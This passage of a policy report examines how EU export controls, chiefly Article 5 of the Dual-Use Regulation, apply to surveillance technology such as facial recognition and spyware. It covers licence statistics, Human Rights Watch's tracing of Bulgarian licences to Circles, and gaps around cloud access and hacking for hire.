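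Whether the product is "specially designed" depends on what the company developed it for. If it was developed for investigators who want to identify people without their knowledge, it is probably a cyber-surveillance item. If it is a general matching program that the company also sells to airports and photo archives, it probably is not, in which case Article 5 does not apply, whatever the buyer intends.

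If the company did develop the software for such investigators, it has to notify BAFA of the sale. Jailing people for peaceful protest is a form of arbitrary detention, which counts as internal repression, and the tender leaves little doubt that the software will contribute to it, so the company is aware of the intended use. BAFA then decides whether the sale needs a licence and, if so, whether to grant one. It could also have required a licence on its own initiative if it had heard of the deal first.

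Now suppose that the cameras are live, and signs beside them announce that the police use facial recognition to find people who take part in demonstrations. Passers-by can then expect surveillance, so the surveillance is no longer covert in the guidelines' sense. The company could argue that it needs no licence under Article 5, even though it knows what the police intend. That would be perverse, because a government that threatens protesters openly would be easier to supply than one that hides what it is doing. BAFA might reply that the definition concerns the product's design, which a customer cannot change by putting up a sign. BAFA would have a better case if the signs mentioned only burglary and car theft, because the police would then be diverting the images to another purpose.

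If a supermarket chain buys the original software to look for shoplifters, the product still meets the definition, but the intended use is not one of the three. The company has nothing to notify unless its checks suggest that the chain will pass the software on to the police or search its footage on their behalf. Under the guidelines, exporters should look for such diversion, and possible abusers include private buyers as well as repressive governments.

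In the last variation, the police are again the buyer, but the tender mentions only "public safety". The company suspects that they will use the software against protesters but has no proof. A German company would not have to notify BAFA, provided it had not ignored information that was easy to find. BAFA could still require a licence because the software "may be" intended for repression, but it would have to learn of the sale some other way. An Italian or Swedish company would need a licence straight away, because both countries have extended the control to exporters who only suspect such use.

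### Use of Article 5 so far

Ten member states had made this extension by May 2026, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), compared with five in October 2024. Besides Italy and Sweden, they are Bulgaria, Croatia, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Romania, Slovenia and, in part, Belgium. Part of the increase probably comes from governments reporting existing laws late, since only one of the national laws, a Flemish decree, is dated after October 2024. Germany and France are not among the ten, and Germany has more makers of covert tools than any other EU country.

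The regulation lets member states adopt the same suspicion test for unlisted items that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction or have a military use in an embargoed country. Sixteen have done so, including Belgium, which has again adopted it only in part. Austria, Finland, the Czech Republic, Latvia, Lithuania and Luxembourg apply the test to these exports but not to surveillance technology. Their exporters are already used to acting on suspicion, which weakens the argument that the test would be too difficult to apply to surveillance technology.

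There is no sign that the other parts of the article have had much effect. As of September 2025, Bromley and Maletta knew of no report that an authority had told an exporter to apply for a licence, or that an exporter had notified an authority. Member states had not used the procedure for shared controls by October 2024. Unreported cases may exist, because a company has little reason to publicise such a notice. The SIPRI commentary suggests that exporters were unsure how to apply the control, which is plausible because so much depends on the words "specially designed". The guidelines came out only in October 2024, three years after the regulation took effect.

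Governments can avoid the problem of definition by listing a product nationally. Germany did this in 2015 for monitoring centres and data retention systems, and gave preventing internal repression as a reason. Spain also controls data retention systems. During the negotiations, the lobby group Business Europe argued that this power to list products nationally made a new EU catch-all unnecessary. A member state could also list facial recognition, but its exporters would then need licences that competitors in neighbouring countries did not.

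### The EU's own additions to the control list

An entry in Annex I would apply in all member states, without proof of what the buyer intended. Until recently the EU added only items that an international regime had already adopted. In January 2024, with Russia blocking new entries at Wassenaar, the Commission published a white paper that proposed uniform EU controls on items that some regime members had blocked but others supported. The white paper identified a delegated act, which lets the Commission itself amend Annex I, as a possible route, according to Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list*.

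The Commission first included such items in its September 2025 update. Agence Europe's *EU updates its list of dual-use items subject to export controls* (2025) lists quantum technologies, semiconductors, advanced computing and high-temperature coatings among the additions. The 2026 update, which took effect on 20 November, added more semiconductor equipment, materials for high-temperature use, technology for gas turbine engines and "certain libraries" in the field of information security, according to *Check your material master*, a guide by the export control software maker AEB. Neither summary mentions facial recognition or any other surveillance tool.

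These updates weaken the objection that business associations raised against the Commission's surveillance list in 2017, that the EU should never list items alone. However, they do not readily justify listing facial recognition. The white paper was about items that had support within a regime but were blocked by a few members, and an entry for facial recognition would first have to win that support.

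## How licences are granted and what escapes them

Once a company has applied for a licence, national authorities decide whether to grant it, and the EU's rules leave them considerable discretion.

### How officials judge an application

The Dual-Use Regulation requires authorities to "take into account" the EU Common Position on arms exports, a 2008 set of criteria for military equipment. The second criterion, which matters most for surveillance technology, requires a state to refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the item for internal repression. It also calls for special caution with countries where UN or European bodies have documented serious human rights violations.

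Officials must refuse a licence for a weapon if there is a clear risk of repression, but for a dual-use item the regulation's wording requires them only to consider that risk, alongside foreign policy, the intended use and the chance that the item will reach somebody else. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) criticises this duty as too weak to prevent exports to governments that are likely to abuse the technology.

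In April 2025, EU governments widened the criterion to cover items that might "facilitate" repression as well as those a buyer might use to "commit" it. The change suits surveillance technology because a phone interceptor injures nobody itself but can help the police find a person they intend to torture. In many states a company can challenge a refusal in court, and the government may then have to show there was a risk that the item would play a part in a serious violation. Bromley and Maletta think the new word could make such refusals easier to defend, because it suggests that the link need not be direct. Switzerland, which is outside the EU, has had a stricter rule since 2015. It refuses licences for internet and mobile phone surveillance goods if there is "reason to believe" that the final recipient will use them for repression.

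The EU also publishes a User's Guide to the criteria, but Bromley and Maletta point out that both documents concentrate on military equipment. Neither explains how to recognise the risks of a surveillance tool. An official assessing an interception system would want to know, for example, whether the buyer's police need a judge's permission to use it and who checks on them afterwards. In 2022 the European Ombudsman twice found deficiencies in how the EU's own institutions had assessed the human rights risks of helping non-EU countries acquire surveillance capabilities.

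### The licence figures

Bromley and Maletta compiled the following figures from the Commission's reports. The figures count licences up to 2021 and applications for 2022. "Other" covers communications monitoring software and forensics tools, which had no entries of their own before 2020. For 2022, it also includes seven applications for other listed items.

| Year | Phone interception | Network surveillance | Intrusion software | Other | Total | Refusals |
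|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 98 | 10 | 7 | – | 115 | no data |
| 2016 | 111 | 3 | 25 | – | 139 | 17 |
| 2017 | 168 | 8 | 16 | – | 192 | 34 |
| 2018 | 127 | 20 | 13 | – | 160 | no data |
| 2019 | 31 | 5 | 8 | – | 44 | 81 |
| 2020 | 24 | 3 | 10 | – | 37 | 32 |
| 2021 | 96 | 1 | 11 | 7 | 115 | 35 |
| 2022 | 216 | 16 | 20 | 36 | 288 | 37 |

In 2022 there were 37 refusals against 288 applications, or roughly one in eight. This is not a true refusal rate, because only 14 member states supplied data for that year, some of the refusals may concern applications from 2021, and some applications from 2022 may not have been decided until 2023.

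The table breaks down refusals by product only for 2017. That year, governments refused 13 exports of intrusion software and licensed 16, while they refused 20 exports of phone interception equipment and licensed 168. They seem to have been much more cautious about intrusion software, although some of those exports may have been security testing tools.

Refusals have since become rarer. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives 330 licences and 20 refusals for 2023, and 293 licences and 13 refusals for 2024, so refusals fell from about 6 per cent of decisions to 4 per cent. The totals are consistent either with officials becoming more lenient or with companies no longer applying for licences they expected to be refused. Of the 320 applications in 2024, which covered 71 destinations, 233 were for telecommunications interception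 systems.

States reported only two licences or applications for digital forensics tools in 2021 and 2022 combined, although at least 15 companies in the EU make them, and none in 2024, according to Mulassano's *Dual-use goods*. Bromley and Maletta suspect that companies are selling tools that fall below the technical threshold.

Another possible explanation, suggested by the Swedish licensing authority, is that forensics tools may fall outside the controls because their makers did not specially design them for covert surveillance. The Swedish company MSAB sells such tools around the world, and trade data show exports to India every year from 2023. Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence that India had misused them. It says the tools can get past a phone's passcode, so the threshold does not obviously exclude them. The Swedish authority also withheld its application figures for 2022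 from the Commission, citing secrecy, and reported none for 2023.

### The exports Human Rights Watch traced

The Commission lists the products and the destinations separately, so readers can't tell which country bought which products. Human Rights Watch asked licensing authorities in all 27 member states for the data they had sent to the Commission. Seven states supplied it: Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Poland and Sweden. Eight authorities, two of them Belgian regions, replied that they had reported no exports of this kind. The other 12 requests failed. Germany, Italy, Greece and Spain refused, and France did not answer.

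Even this data usually listed products and destinations separately, but Human Rights Watch could match them in a few cases. Bulgaria's figures for licences granted showed that in 2022 it approved exports of intrusion software, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan. Poland received applications only for interception systems in 2023 and refused none, so it must have licensed them for Rwanda, which was among the destinations. The governments of Azerbaijan and Rwanda have long records of spying on critics. Overall, the data pointed to exports to more than two dozen countries with histories of surveillance abuses.

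In June 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) described Bulgarian licensing records for one company, Circles. Circles originally operated from Cyprus and has belonged to the same group as the spyware maker NSO since 2014. Between 2018 and 2023, Bulgaria licensed it to export to 15 countries. Six are in Latin America (Mexico, Guatemala, El Salvador, Panama, Brazil and the Dominican Republic) and five are in the Middle East and North Africa (the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Jordan, Israel and Morocco). The others are Serbia, Azerbaijan, Ghana and Malaysia. The customers included intelligence services, police and military bodies, regional governments and private companies.

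The licences covered four types of product. One locates mobile phones through the network, and another intercepts calls remotely, probably by exploiting weaknesses in SS7, the signalling system that connects the world's phone networks. A third sends commands to a mobile operator to change a device's internet address, most likely to intercept the device's data. The fourth is a phone interceptor for use in the field.

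The evidence that Bulgaria granted the licences is strong, because Human Rights Watch checked the documents' metadata and matched their export codes to records that the Bulgarian ministry had released. The documents do not show whether Circles delivered anything, and the company did not answer any of four letters. Some of the licences predate the 2021 regulation, but this is only a partial defence, because the regulation left the main wording on risk assessment much as it was.

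All these cases concern interception, tracking and intrusion tools. Facial recognition usually needs no licence, so a request for licensing data would rarely uncover a sale of it.

The governments defended their decisions. Bulgaria's economy minister wrote that exports that contradict the country's human rights commitments "are not allowed" and that the ministry has "zero tolerance for abuses", but would not discuss Azerbaijan, citing commercial secrecy. Poland replied that several agencies had examined the sale to Rwanda and that "no such risk was identified". That may be true of the buyer, who is unnamed in the data. But Rwandan authorities have used Pegasus spyware against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017, according to Human Rights Watch, so it is hard to see how officials found no risk. The Polish reply also shows that the duty to consider human rights demands little of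 a government that does not have to publish its reasons.

The Commission answered that member states are "solely responsible for licensing decisions". A spokesperson added that the EU had significantly strengthened its controls, according to The Record's *European countries are exporting surveillance tech to countries with poor human rights*. The Commission defended the separate lists by telling Human Rights Watch that there were so few exporters that fuller data might identify them. That concern is reasonable in a country with a single maker, but the regulation itself calls for figures by product, exporting state and destination, and Switzerland already publishes both licences and refusals in enough detail to identify surveillance tools.

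### Cloud access, relocation and services

A company can also supply surveillance technology without sending it anywhere. It keeps the program on a cloud server, and the customer logs in and uses it over the internet. Some firms offer facial recognition this way, and intrusion software may be available in the same form. Brockmann and Héau, in a commentary for SIPRI, identify four steps in such a deal that might count as an export:

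- the company uploads the software to the server
- it gives the customer access
- the cloud provider may gain access to the software during maintenance
- the customer downloads the data that the software has collected.

Governments disagree about which of these steps need a licence. Germany requires one for uploading controlled software to a server outside the EU, and may require a second for giving access to a user outside the EU. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom base the requirement on where the user is. The United States does not regard access as an export in itself if strong encryption prevents the cloud provider from reading the software, unless the customer is on its Entity List of restricted foreign companies and individuals or the server is in a country under an arms embargo. A company that keeps its software on a server at home and gives a foreign police force a password might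 therefore need a licence if it is based in the United Kingdom but not if it is based in the United States. Little is known about how much of the trade works this way.

Firms can also avoid export controls by relocating, and FinFisher's reported move to offices outside the Wassenaar states is the best-known example. However, one European maker of network surveillance systems told SIPRI that being subject to export controls has advantages, such as more political and economic support from its government. A firm can also move within the EU, as Circles did, so that a different authority applies the same rules. Most surveillance tools need no licence to cross a border between member states.

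Hacking for hire is harder still to control, because the client pays for the contents of someone's email account and may never receive the tool that opened it. If no controlled item crosses a border, the hackers may not need an export licence. Two national laws apply to some of these services. Since 2015 Germany has controlled technical support for surveillance tools already exported, a rule the EU did not copy into its regulation. Switzerland requires companies to notify the government before they provide security services abroad, and prohibits services that could undermine its obligations under international law, including human rights law. Bromley and Maletta think the Swiss law could in some circumstances cover hacking for hire, particularly when the client is a foreign government.

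### Whether to license the trade at all

Many NGOs and human rights experts would rather ban much of this trade, especially spyware, because they fear that licensing gives it official approval. Circles, for example, could show its customers a Bulgarian licence. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights has supported a moratorium on export licences for surveillance technology. It would last until technical limits can confine the tools to lawful uses, or until exporters can ensure that the tools go only to countries where an independent court must authorise their use.

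Bromley and Maletta acknowledge that export controls risk legitimising the trade, but consider them a necessary part of any attempt to regulate it. They point out that licensing, in addition to bringing records and conditions, gives prosecutors a case against companies that export without permission.

The argument about records is persuasive. Without Bulgaria's licensing files, people outside the deals might never have known who Circles' customers were, though Human Rights Watch had to obtain the files itself. There is less evidence on prosecution. The European Commission reports that member states imposed 144 penalties for breaches of dual-use export controls in 2024, but does not say how many involved surveillance technology. In one of the most prominent cases against a European supplier, French judges charged four executives of Amesys with complicity in torture in Libya and Egypt, an offence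 that can apply whether or not the exports were licensed. The executives deny the charges.

The two positions are also closer than they seem, because a moratorium on licences stops sales only of products that need a licence. A government that wanted to use a moratorium to stop sales of facial recognition would first have to make the technology subject to export controls.

### Sanctions and the Entity List

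The United States has put direct pressure on spyware makers. Suppliers need a licence to provide American goods or software to a company on the Entity List, though the listing does not restrict the company's own sales. In November 2021 the Commerce Department listed NSO Group and three other firms, and in July 2023 it added four companies linked to Intellexa and Cytrox, three of them in EU member states. In 2024 the Treasury sanctioned people and companies in the Intellexa group. Bromley and Maletta report that these measures are widely credited with a significant effect on their targets, helped by limits on American agencies' own purchases of spyware. In May 2025 the Trump administration reportedly declined to remove NSO from the list.

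EU sanctions have mostly targeted destination countries. Since 2011 the EU has restricted exports of equipment for monitoring internet or telephone communications to Iran, Syria, Myanmar, Venezuela, Belarus and Russia. The annexes appear to cover all seven of SIPRI's covert surveillance categories, and governments must refuse a licence if the buyer might use the equipment for a prohibited purpose. This rule is much firmer than the duty to take human rights into account, but it applies to only a few countries. Because the restrictions concern communications, they would not normally cover facial recognition.

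### The review of the EU rules

The European Commission began an overall evaluation of the Dual-Use Regulation in June 2026, according to its *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). The public could comment from 23 July to 15 October. The Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* confirms that the evaluation includes Article 5, the catch-all for surveillance technology. MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reported the Commission as saying that changes may be needed to deal with new security threats while reducing the burden on business. Human Rights Watch wants the review to produce stricter duties on exporters to investigate their customers, and public data that link each product to its destination.

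In September 2025, Bromley and Maletta recommended that all states agree on minimum standards for publishing licence data, share more information with one another, and work with the companies that make surveillance technology to write guidance on assessing its export. They also proposed a global commitment to put spyware under export controls, possibly through a new UN forum on digital security.

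Proposals for the EU include requiring licences for transfers of listed surveillance tools between member states, training officials, settling how the rules apply to cloud services, and examining whether EU sanctions could target spyware makers, as US sanctions do.

To close gaps in the controls, they ask states to look beyond covert tools and consider new list entries and catch-alls for facial recognition, other biometric tools and social media analytics. They mention Article 5 as one route for EU members, but it would do little for facial recognition unless the EU amended the regulation's definition of a cyber-surveillance item.
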